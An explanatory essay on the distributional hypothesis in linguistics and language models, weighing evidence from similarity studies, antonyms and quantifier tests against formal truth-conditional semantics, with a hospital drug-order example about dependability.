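# Is distributional semantics a theorem or a heuristic, and can dependable systems rely on it?

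## What does the distributional hypothesis claim, and how do language models use it?

Distributional semantics is a family of theories and methods that represent a word's meaning by the contexts in which it occurs. It rests on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists worked the idea out by hand in the 1950s, and engineers later built it into search engines. Large language models, the programs behind current chat assistants, learn from the same sort of evidence, namely which words appear near each other in a large amount of text.

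A hospital doctor might type "hold the warfarin until Thursday" into a patient's record, and a language model might turn the note into an entry in the drug schedule. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and holding a drug on a ward means not giving it, though almost everywhere else "hold" means "keep". "Continue the warfarin until Thursday" is an equally ordinary note that differs by one word, but following it would be dangerous for a patient who has surgery on Wednesday. A model trained on enough clinical text will very probably interpret "hold" correctly. But has anyone proved the link between distribution and meaning that the model depends on here, or is it a rule of thumb that usually works? And can a system that has to be right every time, in a hospital, a signal box or a benefits office, depend on it?

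### Harris and Firth

The American linguist Zellig Harris wanted to analyse languages without starting from meaning. *Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) defines the distribution of an element (a sound, a part of a word, or a word) as the sum of all its environments. An environment consists of the other elements around it in an utterance, each in its position. Harris excluded meaning because nobody has an independent chart of meanings to compare a grammar with, so a linguist who relies on meaning whenever the analysis gets hard cannot check the result.

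One of Harris's examples is whether *persist* and *person* each have one meaningful part or two. Thinking about what they mean does not settle it. But English also has *consist*, *resist*, *pertain* and *contain*, so *per-* and *-sist* recombine with other pieces, and there is no such set for *person*. Harris therefore counted two parts in *persist* and one in *person*. In the field's founding paper, he let linguists use meaning "heuristically", to guess at an answer, as long as distribution decided it.

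Harris's claim about meaning is more modest than its reputation suggests. If A and B differ in meaning more than A and C do, he wrote, "we will often find" that the distributions of A and B also differ more. He compared *oculist*, *eye-doctor* and *lawyer*. As a collection of utterances grows, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* turn up in almost the same environments, apart from sentences that mention both, such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor under a fancier name. *Lawyer* appears in some of those environments but not in many others. Harris added that the comparison depends on what people say, whether or not it is true. Someone might have had their eyes examined by the same lawyer for twenty years, but people rarely say so, and rarely offer *lawyer* when a linguist asks them to fill the gap in such a sentence.

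He also conceded that no one can list all of a word's environments or fully define its meaning from them. The hypothesis was disputed from the start. A footnote records that the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist pair to him, did not believe anyone could show that differences in meaning correspond to differences in distribution.

Firth, a linguist in London, wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955* (1957). His example was *ass*, as in "you silly ass". Part of the word's meaning is its habit of appearing with such words, which Firth called collocation. In the same way, *cows* goes with *milk*, but *tigresses* does not. Collocation was one of several levels of description for Firth, and he warned readers not to confuse it with context. His "context of situation" includes the people present, what they do,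 the objects around them and the effect of what they say. In a hospital, that would include the patient, the drug trolley and an operation planned for Wednesday. A body of text contains those things only where somebody wrote them down.

Brunila and LaViolette (2022) read Firth and Harris closely in *What company do words keep?* and conclude that language technology took its motto from Firth and its outlook from Harris. That seems right, and unfortunately people now quote Firth's motto in support of a view of context that he rejected.

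### The weak version and the strong version

Later writers state the hypothesis in ways that are not equivalent. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, collects several versions. In one from 1965, words similar in meaning occur in similar contexts. In one from 2005, words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. These claims are converses, and neither implies the other. A program that starts from text needs the 2005 version, because it has only contexts to work from. Harris gave a counterexample to any exceptionless form of the hypothesis in a 1951 book, which Brunila and LaViolette quote. A speaker can report having "bumped into a pole" after a minor accident or after a chance meeting with an East European.

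There is also disagreement about how strong the link between distribution and meaning is. On the weak version of the hypothesis, distribution is evidence of meaning, while on the strong version it determines meaning or constitutes it.

*Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008) describes the weak version of the distributional hypothesis as a method that exploits a correlation. Meaning constrains which words people combine, so an analyst can infer meaning from those combinations without assuming that they constitute it. Lenci's strong version is a hypothesis about the mind, that repeatedly encountering a word in its contexts causes a person to form a representation of its meaning. This is narrower than the claim that distribution determines meaning outright, and psychologists can test it. It may also hold for some words but not others. Lenci thinks people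 are unlikely to learn *walk* or *dog* without some experience of walking and of dogs, but probably learn *society* and *idea* mostly from language.

Sahlgren goes further and argues that distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning, given the structuralist assumption that a word has linguistic meaning only through its differences from other words in the same language. He uses Saussure's example of French *mouton* and English *sheep*, which can refer to the same animal but occupy different places in their languages because English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat. The argument works if one grants the assumption, but the assumption already excludes reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, from linguistic meaning. The doctor's note refers to a particular drug and a particular Thursday, and an account of meaning that omits both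 is of limited use to the nurse.

Harris's own position is hard to classify as weak or strong. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), he qualifies his claim with "often" and writes of correlation, which supports the weak version but not the strong one. By 1968 he was writing, in a passage Sahlgren quotes, that the linguistic meanings a structure carries can only be due to relations among its elements. Brunila and LaViolette read his mature view as holding that form constitutes meaning.

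### From contexts to vectors

A set of Cambridge lecture slides, *Distributional semantics*, illustrates the idea behind the hypothesis with the word *scrumpy*. In one sentence it is sharp and very strong, in another it is a famous local product to taste, and in a third people spend hours in the pub drinking it. A reader who has never seen the word will guess from these contexts alone that it is an alcoholic drink (it is a rough cider).

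To get a machine to do something similar, a programmer first decides what counts as a context: a whole document, a sentence, or a few words on either side. The program then counts how often each word occurs in each context. The row of counts for a word is its vector, an ordered list of numbers. Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, include in their definition of such models that the numbers come from frequencies in text, because this connects the models to the distributional hypothesis. Most systems then reweight the counts so that very common words do not outweigh the rest.

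In this invented example with three contexts, each number is how often the word on the left occurs near the word at the top.

| | examined | prescription | court |
|---|---|---|---|
| oculist | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| eye-doctor | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| lawyer | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, each of which is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. For *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, the top is 6×12 + 4×7 + 0×1 = 100 and the lengths are √52 and √194, which gives 0.996. For *oculist* and *lawyer*, the top is 16 and the lengths are √52 and √105, which gives 0.22. Because counts are never negative, the cosine runs from 0 for words that share no contexts to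 1 for words whose contexts occur in identical proportions. *Eye-doctor* is about twice as frequent as *oculist* in the table, but this doesn't affect the cosine, which depends only on the directions of the vectors.

The arithmetic so far describes only how words are used. Anyone who reads 0.996 as a similarity of meaning is applying the distributional hypothesis. Lenci explicitly says that one may treat distances between vectors as distances between meanings if one has already adopted the hypothesis.

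The kind of similarity a program finds also depends on how it uses the counts. Sahlgren distinguishes words that occur together, such as *hermetically* and *sealed*, from words that can replace each other, such as *hungry* and *thirsty* after "the wolf is". A program finds the first kind by counting which words appear side by side, and the second by comparing the neighbours that words share. Words that can replace each other can still have opposite meanings, as *hold* and *continue* do before "the warfarin until Thursday".

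### From vectors to the next token

A language model does not keep a table of counts like this one. It first breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it generates text by repeatedly choosing a token to add. What it learns in its main phase of training is a probability for each possible token given the context so far, written

p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the token at position i. Training consists of adjusting the model's internal numbers so that the penalty −log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), added up over all positions in the training text, becomes as small as possible. If the model had given the token that really came next a probability of one half, the penalty at that position is about 0.7 (with natural logarithms). If it had given it one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. No part of this next-token objective mentions meaning, and nobody has to label the text with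 what it means.

Harris proposed a similar pencil-and-paper procedure, which also extracted structure from what can come next. To find where one meaningful part of an utterance ends, he suggested counting how many different sounds can follow the utterance's first sound, then its first two, then its first three, and so on, and marking a tentative boundary where the number peaks.

Mickus's *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis* makes a clear case for calling next-token prediction distributional. Take the sentence "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM." In a large body of text, almost all the words that fill this gap will be days of the week. If these words are also interchangeable in their other contexts, Harris's method treats them as a substitution set, which the analyst can use to find more sets. In "The university is closed this Wednesday" and "The library is closed this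 Sunday," the contexts of *university* and *library* now count as equivalent because they differ only in the day of the week, so the two words form another set.

A language model does the same job with probabilities. Given the office sentence, it should put most of its probability on the days of the week and almost none on *the* or *of*. Mickus therefore counts a model as distributional if it assigns probabilities to terms given a context, derives those probabilities from a body of text, and can apply them beyond that text. Next-token predictors and models that fill in a blank in the middle of a sentence both qualify. Several older methods for learning word vectors have objectives of the same or a similar form, and for one of these methods researchers have proved a link to co-occurrence statistics. The main difference from Harris is that membership of a set becomes a matter of degree. *Tuesday*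 may fit the gap better than *Sunday*, and *Christmas Eve* may fit it a little.

Mickus remarks that which day appeared in a given sentence is somewhat irrelevant to whether a model is good, since a good model has to represent all the days that could have appeared. That standard is sensible for a linguist, but a person standing outside the office wants to know which day the door will open. To answer that, the model needs more context than the sentence provides, such as a notice or an earlier message it has processed. The same is true of the drug schedule, where "Thursday" and "Tuesday" are near-perfect substitutes but only one of them is in the order.

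Mickus also leaves out models trained further on human feedback. Nearly all commercial assistants have had such post-training, so next-token prediction on raw text describes most, but not all, of how they learn.

Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* that the success of these systems is strong evidence for the distributional hypothesis. They reason that a language model receives only sequences of symbols, so it must have learned whatever it knows from relations among those symbols. Since its command of language is reasonably human-like, they conclude that the distributional hypothesis is sufficient for reasonably human-like performance. This is a good argument against the view that text carries only trivial information about meaning. It gives less support to the strong version of the hypothesis, because a model could learn meaning from distributional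 patterns even if meaning doesn't consist in them. "Reasonably human-like" also describes performance in general and sets no limit on how often a model gets a word like *hold* wrong. Zimmerman and colleagues ask readers to treat many of their broader claims as conjectures.

### Theorem, empirical hypothesis, heuristic

A theorem is a statement proved from explicit assumptions, and it is guaranteed only where those assumptions hold. For example, we can know without a survey that among any thirteen people, at least two have birthdays in the same month. Harris noted in a footnote that each line of a mathematical proof must be a theorem or follow from an earlier line in a set way, while ordinary conversation follows no such rule. To turn the distributional hypothesis into a theorem, one would have to define "context", define "meaning" without mentioning distribution (otherwise the result would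 be true by definition), state how speakers produce text, and then derive similarity of meaning from similarity of context. The result would apply to real English to the extent that speakers behave as the assumptions require.

An empirical hypothesis is a claim about the world that observation can support or refute, and it may have exceptions. For example, coffee late in the evening keeps people awake, even though some people sleep well after it. We can test the distributional hypothesis as an empirical claim by comparing the cosines between word vectors with a separate measure of meaning, such as people's ratings of how alike two words are. If ratings and cosines rise together over many pairs of words, the results support the hypothesis; if they don't, the results count against it. Harris's "often" and Turney and Pantel's "tend to" both allow for exceptions, as an empirical claim can, and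 Lenci says that the adequacy of distributional representations is an empirical issue.

A heuristic is a method that often gives the right result but doesn't guarantee it in any particular case. For example, a traveller might choose the busier of two restaurants in an unfamiliar town. A dictionary editor uses the distributional hypothesis as a heuristic when they list a word's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, treat them as candidate synonyms, and remove the bad ones. Evaluating a heuristic requires evidence of how often it succeeds, on what kinds of material, and how it fails.

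The title question asks whether distributional semantics is a theorem or a heuristic, but a third label, empirical claim, may well fit best. The labels can also overlap, since a well-supported empirical claim about words in general makes it reasonable to use a heuristic on a particular word. Lenci and Sahlgren's *Distributional Semantics* presents the field as a theoretical model, a practical methodology, a computational framework and a cognitive hypothesis all at once, and success in one of these roles does not carry over to the others. Sahlgren had earlier called the hypothesis "a strong methodological claim with a weak semantic foundation". It gives analysts a method, comparing distributions, but does not specify which differences of meaning the comparison will reveal. According to Lenci's *What distributional semantics can (and cannot) tell us about meaning*, it is still an open question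 whether co-occurrence gives more than a shallow proxy for meaning.

A system is dependable if people can justifiably rely on it. Dependability includes both reliability (the system keeps doing its job correctly) and safety (it does not cause serious harm). Even a system that has never failed is not dependable unless someone has good grounds for expecting that to continue. A correlation across the whole vocabulary of English describes averages, but the hospital needs grounds for confidence about the next note a doctor types, even if it contains the word *hold*.

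## How well does a word's distribution predict its meaning?

Psychologists have mostly tested the distributional hypothesis against people's ratings of similarity. In 1965 Rubenstein and Goodenough had 51 people judge 65 pairs of nouns. According to *A New Set of Norms for Semantic Relatedness Measures* (Szumlanski, Gomez and Sims, 2013), participants read all the pairs on slips of paper, sorted the slips by "similarity of meaning", and scored each pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 4 (strongly synonymous).

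Rubenstein and Goodenough then measured the proportion of context words that the two nouns in each pair shared, using several definitions of context. Pairs with more similar meanings did share more of their contexts, which made this one of the earliest experiments to support the hypothesis. But they concluded from the shape of the curves that shared context is a reliable sign of similarity only when the pair is very similar in meaning.

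Miller and Charles (1991), in *Contextual correlates of semantic similarity*, collected new ratings for 30 of the same pairs. Their averages matched the 1965 averages with a correlation of r = 0.97, where r is 1 if two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. To measure similarity of context, they removed two words from a set of sentences and asked people to sort the sentences by which word was missing. The more alike two nouns were in meaning, the worse people did at telling their contexts apart, in both of the sentence collections tested. Miller and Charles limited their conclusion to words of one language that belong to the same syntactic and semantic categories, and said that it applies "on average".

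Both studies are correlational, since nobody changed a word's contexts to see whether its meaning changed too. Both are compatible with Lenci's weak version of the distributional hypothesis, in which a word's meaning shapes its distribution and the analyst infers the meaning from the distribution. This inference works well as long as few things other than meaning shape the distribution.

### The synonym test

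Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, set a program a vocabulary exam. Their method, latent semantic analysis (LSA), starts from a table M with a row for each word and a column for each document, and then compresses it:

M ≈ Uₖ Σₖ Vₖᵀ

The right-hand side is a product of three smaller tables that keeps only the k strongest patterns in the original, with k typically around 300. Lenci (2018), in *Distributional Models of Word Meaning*, explains that the table is compressed because the raw table represents every context as unrelated to every other, though many are nearly the same. After compression, two words that never share a document can still have similar vectors if they occur in similar documents.

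*Distributional Semantics: Meaning Through Culture and Interaction* (Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2024) reports that LSA scored 64.4% on the synonym section of TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. Non-native applicants to English-speaking universities scored about the same. *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy* (Freitag, Blume and colleagues, 2005) points out that the test has only 80 questions, which raises doubts about statistical significance. The standard error of the score is √(0.644 × 0.356 / 80), or about 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 54% to 75%. The whole interval is far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but LSA still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

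Landauer and Dumais offered two readings of the result. The conservative reading, which seems secure, is that usage statistics alone contain much of the information people need to answer vocabulary questions. The radical reading is that something like LSA's mechanism underlies human learning in general. To support it, they found that LSA improved with each paragraph of text at about the same rate as schoolchildren. The radical reading doesn't follow from this, because two learners can improve at the same rate by different means. Landauer and Dumais themselves warned that matching human performance on a problem doesn't prove that a model solves it the way people do.

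LSA did less well on a subtler task, predicting how typical people judge something to be of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, for example). Connell and Ramscar (2001) found a rank correlation of 0.515 between LSA and people's judgements, which is well beyond chance but leaves most of the variation in the judgements unexplained.

### Changing the contexts

If contexts shape what people take a word to mean, changing the contexts should change the meaning they infer. McDonald and Ramscar (2001), in *Testing the Distributional Hypothesis*, tried this with 48 people and 20 words that most of them partly knew, such as *samovar*. For each word they wrote two short paragraphs that used it four times. In one, hotel guests serve themselves tea from a samovar at the table, as they might from an urn. In the other, a traveller boils water each morning in a blackened samovar,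 which he thinks someone will eventually replace with an electric one. They chose words like *boiled* and *electric* because they occur unusually often near *kettle* in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of English.

Each participant read one paragraph for each of 20 words and rated similarity on a seven-point scale, for example how similar a samovar was to an urn or to a kettle. The ratings moved towards whichever object the paragraph favoured (F(1,47) = 60.04, p < 0.001). A second experiment used invented words such as *balak*, because the first paragraphs might only have reminded people of things they already knew about the real words. The effect appeared again with 20 new participants (F(1,19) = 159.83, p < 0.001).

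This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters controlled the contexts, and it supports Lenci's strong version, which is about what happens in people's minds. But McDonald and Ramscar's claim that they varied only distributional information is hard to accept, because the two paragraphs also describe different situations. Someone who reads that a traveller boils water in a balak can infer that it's a sort of kettle from knowing what kettles are for, without any sense of which words usually appear near *kettle*. A vector model given the same paragraphs shifted in the same direction as the readers, so word counts could have produced the effect, but the experiment can't show that they did. The participants also gave their ratings straight after reading, and McDonald and Ramscar suspect that the effect would fade with time.

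### What a high correlation leaves open

Programs now appear to predict Miller and Charles's classic similarity ratings almost as well as a person does. Szumlanski and colleagues report that a measure built from how often words occur together in Wikipedia correlates with the ratings at r = 0.85. Resnik (1995), in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, put the upper bound for a program at 0.90, the average correlation between one person's ratings and the group's.

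The first reason to be careful with r = 0.85 is that it still allows large errors on individual pairs. A linear prediction of a pair's rating from the program's score has a typical error of √(1 − 0.85²), or 0.53, times the standard deviation of the ratings. That standard deviation is about 1.4 for the 30 ratings, so the prediction is typically off by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

The other is that the 30 pairs make the task easier than it sounds. Fourteen have ratings of 2.8 or more, sixteen have ratings below 1.7, and none fall in between. A program that gave every pair in the first group a 1 and every pair in the second a 0 would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the human ratings, higher than Resnik's bound for people. A high score on this test is therefore compatible with Rubenstein and Goodenough's finding that context reliably identifies only very similar pairs.

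A high correlation justifies some uses, such as adding a word's near neighbours to a search query, where an occasional bad suggestion does little harm. It doesn't justify confidence about a particular word, because the exceptions are concentrated in certain kinds of word. Someone whose work involves many of those words will see far more errors than the average suggests. The ratings also cover only isolated words, so they can't show whether a program will interpret a whole sentence correctly, let alone one containing "not" or "every".

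### Opposites

Antonyms are the best-known exception. These invented counts work like the earlier ones for *oculist* and *lawyer*.

| | weather | water | tap | boil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 40 | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| cold | 50 | 50 | 35 | 1 |
| scalding | 2 | 40 | 10 | 8 |

The cosine of *hot* and *cold* is 6,055 / (78.3 × 78.9), or 0.98. For *hot* and *scalding* it is 2,820 / (78.3 × 42.0), or 0.86. A program that picks the nearest neighbour as a synonym would therefore replace *hot* with *cold*. This happens because people describe the same things as hot or cold, but hardly anyone describes the weather as scalding.

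Reweighting the counts doesn't necessarily help. According to Lenci, the most common scheme is positive pointwise mutual information:

PPMI(t, c) = max(0, log₂ [p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c))])

Here p(t, c) is the probability of finding word t with context c, and p(t) and p(c) are their separate probabilities. A context gets a weight above zero only if the word occurs with it more often than expected by chance. With the twelve counts above, reweighting lowers the cosine of *hot* and *cold* to 0.91, but it lowers the cosine of *hot* and *scalding* to 0, because *weather* is the only context that still has any weight for *hot*. Twelve counts are far too few for a real system, but they show that reweighting can make the problem worse.

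Charles and Miller (1989), in *Contexts of antonymous adjectives*, argued that antonyms are a counterexample only to crude ways of counting, not to the distributional hypothesis. When they used the sorting task on directly opposite adjectives, people could easily tell the contexts apart, whether they saw whole sentences or just phrases. Charles and Miller concluded that words with different meanings normally appear in discernibly different contexts. People learn to associate *hot* with *cold* because the two often appear in the same sentence, not because one can replace the other.

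This is a good defence of the hypothesis on average, but the people doing the sorting could use their knowledge of the situations in the sentences, which a table of counts leaves out. Some sentences also give no clue to a missing word. If someone blanks out the verb in "Hold the warfarin until Thursday", no reader can tell from what remains whether it was *hold* or *continue*.

### Related words and rare words

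A word's neighbours may also be related to it without being similar, as "journey" is to "car". When Szumlanski and colleagues asked people how closely related Miller and Charles's word pairs were, instead of how similar, some of the scores changed a great deal.

| Pair | Similarity (0–4) | Relatedness (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| car, automobile | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| journey, car | 1.16 | 3.00 |
| food, rooster | 0.89 | 2.59 |
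| forest, graveyard | 0.84 | 2.01 |
| noon, string | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Across all 30 pairs, the two sets of ratings still correlate at 0.91, another example of a high correlation despite large differences on individual pairs. A program's score also depends heavily on which set of ratings it is tested against. On a new set of 122 pairs rated for relatedness, the Wikipedia measure's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Another measure, which counts the steps between two words in the hand-built dictionary WordNet, fell from 0.76 to 0.23.

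Test designers have not always separated similarity from association. The instructions for WordSim353, a widely used set of ratings, asked people to rate similarity but to count antonyms as similar. A program that puts *cold* next to *hot* would do well on such pairs, so the test does not detect part of the antonym problem. The instructions for SimLex-999, a later set of 999 pairs, tell raters to give low scores to words that are merely associated.

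Programmers can partly control which relation between words they capture by choosing the context. Lenci notes that counting the documents each word appears in tends to group words on the same topic, such as *car* and *race*, while counting neighbouring words tends to group words for things with shared attributes, such as *car* and *van*. Neither choice separates *hot* from *cold*, which share a topic and most of their attributes.

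Rare words pose a different problem because there is little evidence about how they are used. The rarest of McDonald and Ramscar's half-known words occurs about 13 times in the 100 million words of the British National Corpus. Lenci points out that word frequencies are so uneven that many possible combinations never appear in a collection of text of any size. A zero in the table may mean that people avoid a combination or that nobody has written it yet. Freitag and colleagues' larger synonym test, which has thousands of questions, contains only words frequent enough for a sound comparison. That's sensible for comparing methods, but a hospital can't use a good score on the test to judge how well a method handles the name of a rarely prescribed drug.

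One remedy is to build a word's vector from the vectors of its pieces. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe a model of this type that connects *scarceness* with *rarity* by matching *scarce* with *rar* and *-ness* with *-ity*. This works where the pieces carry meaning, as they often do in English, but it's riskier with drug names. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine is an antihistamine, though their names look similar.

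### Do richer contexts and larger models remove the exceptions?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that all these failures come from having too few contexts. Four columns can't separate *hot* from *cold*, but real usage has thousands of contexts, and some of them will. Suppose we add the context *burn* to the invented table, with counts of 20 for *hot*, 0 for *cold* and 15 for *scalding*. *Cold* is still nearer to *hot*, at 0.95 against 0.87 for *scalding*. If the counts are 60, 0 and 30 instead, *scalding* is nearer, at 0.91 against 0.78. So adding contexts can fix the failure, but a context that separates the words has to be frequent, or the method has to give it a lot of weight.

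Collecting more text of the same kind wouldn't have the same effect. It would make the counts for rare words more reliable, but if people use *hot* and *cold* in nearly the same proportions with *weather*, *water* and *tap*, a larger collection would only measure that similarity more precisely.

Language models have a better way of finding the contexts that matter. Their training penalises bad predictions, so it rewards any distinction that helps predict what comes next. A patient's record will probably show no doses on Tuesday or Wednesday after "Hold the warfarin until Thursday", but will probably show doses on those days after "Continue the warfarin until Thursday". A model that treated the two verbs alike would predict those entries badly, so training would push it to separate them. Training does the same job as the extra column in the table, but over long stretches of text and for every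 word at once.

There is some direct evidence that this works. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen cite several studies in which word vectors from language models outperformed those from older methods. A language model also gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so *ape* has different vectors in "the ape ate a banana" and "went ape", whereas older methods gave both uses the same one. This handles many words with several senses, provided the surrounding text shows which sense is meant. It wouldn't help with Harris's example of a speaker who bumped into a pole and said nothing more about it.

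The studies behind that comparison date from 2018 to 2020, and the models in them were much smaller than today's, so they are a poor guide to how many exceptions remain. Any current chat assistant can say that *cold* is the opposite of *hot*, which suggests that the antonym problem in its simple form is limited to the older methods. But a better average over word pairs doesn't show how often a model misreads *hold* in a drug order, which has to be measured on drug orders.

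## What does a formal model of meaning guarantee?

Before an operation, an anaesthetist needs to know which patients have an empty stomach. Suppose a nurse writes "Every patient has not eaten" above a list that includes Ada, and the anaesthetist concludes that Ada has not eaten. Counting which words appear near each other won't establish whether this conclusion must be true if the note is, but logic can, once someone has stated the conditions under which the note is true.

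In truth-conditional semantics, understanding a statement means knowing its truth conditions, that is, what a situation has to be like for the statement to be true. Its rules calculate the truth conditions of a sentence from the meanings of its words and the way the grammar combines them. The American logician Richard Montague worked out such rules for a part of English around 1970, using methods that logicians had developed for artificial languages.

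### One sentence and one proof

Sun and Venant (2026), in *Q-COMP*, use a compact version of the rules. A situation consists of a set D of individuals, plus an assignment that gives each noun or verb the set of individuals it applies to. Quantifiers such as "every" and "no" express relations between two sets, an idea that Sun and Venant take from the logician Jon Barwise and the linguist Robin Cooper:

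every(X, Y) is true if and only if X ⊆ Y

no(X, Y) is true if and only if X ∩ Y = ∅

The first condition holds when everything in X is also in Y, and the second when nothing is in both.

Let P be the set of patients and E the set of individuals who have eaten. "Has not eaten" then applies to everyone in D who is outside E, a set that logicians write D \ E. Putting this into the rule for "every" gives the truth conditions of the nurse's note:

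"Every patient has not eaten" is true if and only if P ⊆ D \ E

For example, let D contain Ada, Ben and Cara. Ada and Ben are patients who have eaten nothing, and Cara is a nurse who has eaten. D \ E contains Ada and Ben, so it includes every patient and the sentence is true. If Ben eats, D \ E contains only Ada and the sentence becomes false.

In the anaesthetist's inference, "Every patient has not eaten" and "Ada is a patient" together entail "Ada has not eaten". In any situation where both premises are true, everything in P is in D \ E by the first premise, and Ada is in P by the second. So Ada is in D \ E and therefore outside E, which is the truth condition of the conclusion.

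The proof does not depend on how many people are in D, who they are, or what "patient" and "eaten" mean, so it holds in every situation of this kind, including ones nobody has examined. Checking a million wards and finding no exception would be strong evidence, but weaker than the proof.

### What the proof leaves open

"All that glitters is not gold" means that not everything that glitters is gold. Similarly, "Every patient has not eaten" can mean that not every patient has eaten. On that reading, "not" applies to the whole sentence, and the sentence is true when P is not contained in E. The inference about Ada then fails, because if Ada has had breakfast and Ben hasn't, the note is true and the conclusion is false.

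So the theorem is about a formula that someone has to choose. A proof-checking program can confirm every step from P ⊆ D \ E to the conclusion without detecting that the nurse meant the other reading, so Ada would still be at risk even though the proof is valid.

The rules may also fit English badly. If the list has no patients on it, P is empty, and the empty set is contained in every set, so "Every patient has not eaten" comes out true. Most people would find that strange to say about an empty ward. "Some" raises a similar problem. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "Some circles are blue" is compatible with all of them being blue, though a listener usually assumes otherwise. Linguists explain both mismatches mostly by what speakers take for granted, but those explanations are empirical claims about people, which the proof doesn't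 establish.

### Why a similarity score can't do the same job

Entailment has a direction. "Ada is a patient who has not eaten" entails "Ada has not eaten", but the reverse doesn't hold, since Ada might be a visitor. The cosine of two vectors is the same in both orders, so no cosine threshold can capture the difference. The calculation also doesn't involve a situation, so it can't determine whether a sentence is true or false.

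A sentence can score as more similar to its opposite than to its paraphrase. The simplest way to get a vector for a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words. Suppose, unrealistically, that all word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Then "Every patient has not eaten" has a cosine of 4/√20, or 0.89, with "Every patient has eaten", because they share four words. Its cosine with "No patient has eaten", which means the same thing on the first reading, is only 3/√20, or 0.67, because they share three.

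Engineers can train another program to predict entailment from vectors, and it may do well, but they would have to measure its accuracy. Language models also do much more than add vectors, and separate theorems address whether entailments could be extracted from an ideal model's probabilities.

### How much language do the rules cover?

The formal approach achieves certainty by covering only a small part of language. Montague's best-known paper, *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (1973), has rules for only a few dozen words. Later linguists extended the rules to many more constructions, but someone has to write each extension. Sun and Venant's program computes meanings exactly for French descriptions of six objects, with four shapes, one relation ("connected to") and five quantifiers. Even in this small domain, they had to choose between readings. In "triangle connected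 to at least one circle connected to two squares", either the circle or the triangle could be connected to the squares.

Some ordinary words can't be given exact rules. In the standard account, "Many patients have eaten" is true if the number of patients who have eaten exceeds some threshold n, which depends on the context. That is probably correct, but a program can't calculate whether the sentence is true until it has a value for n.

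Word meanings are a bigger gap. In the proof above, "patient" was just a set. The rules don't include the facts that patients are people or that warfarin slows clotting unless someone adds each one as an axiom. Clarke (2007), in *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language*, gives an example from a competition in which programs had to decide whether one sentence implies another. The first sentence says Budapest was "once called the 'Queen of the Danube'", and the second says it "was once popularly known" by that name. The expected answer was yes, but a strict logician would say no, because only one poet may have called the city that. To get the expected answer, a logical system needs an extra axiom about names that isn't quite true.

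Clarke credits the logical tradition with theories that allow a complete description of language, from words to sentences and beyond. That seems a fair account of what the tradition aims to do, but much less so of what it does in practice. In the same competition, 22 of the 41 entries used statistics from text collections or the web, although Clarke points out that no linguistic theory explained how such statistics could determine entailment between sentences. Their designers presumably needed a method that gave an answer for every pair.

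The doctor's note "Hold the warfarin until Thursday" shows the same problem. It's an order, so it's neither true nor false, and a formal account has to replace truth conditions with something like the conditions for obeying it. The account also has to specify whether the patient gets a dose on Thursday, but the note leaves this unclear and logic can't recover what the doctor meant. A guess based on how doctors normally write such notes would often be right, and distributional methods are good at making such guesses.

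### How language models handle "not" and "every"

Researchers often describe the two approaches as complementary, with distributional methods good at vague, context-dependent meaning and formal ones good at exact inference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, tested whether language models fit this picture. They asked people and models questions such as "There are 500 balls. 234 of them are yellow. Are many balls yellow?" For "many", "few", "more than half" and "less than half", they found the proportion at which the answers switched between no and yes.

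The models, which included GPT-4o, were closer to people on the exact expressions than on the vague ones, the opposite of what the usual view predicts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that either language models aren't distributional models or distributional models can capture more than people thought, and they find the first option hard to defend. This is a good argument against assuming in advance that distributional models can't capture exact meaning. But agreeing with people about where "more than half" begins is much weaker than drawing valid conclusions every time.

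Earlier models, now obsolete, had been much worse. Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for Learning with Language Models*, found that BERT-large couldn't reliably tell whether "Everything is blue" was true of a list of two objects, and RoBERTa-large couldn't for a list of five. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, tested 22 models on sentences like "Few children like toys" and found that larger models did worse overall. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, disagreed, finding that larger models did worse on "most" rather than "few".

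Sun and Venant's test is more demanding because it nests quantifiers, as in "triangle connected to all the diamonds connected to at least one circle". Their program worked out the correct answers from the rules, so the test measures agreement with formal semantics directly. Asked to find all the matching objects, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time with one quantifier, 71% with two and 30% with four. Repeating the one-quantifier step four times with independent errors would give about 92% accuracy (0.98⁴), so knowing what each quantifier means was evidently not enough to interpret them when nested.

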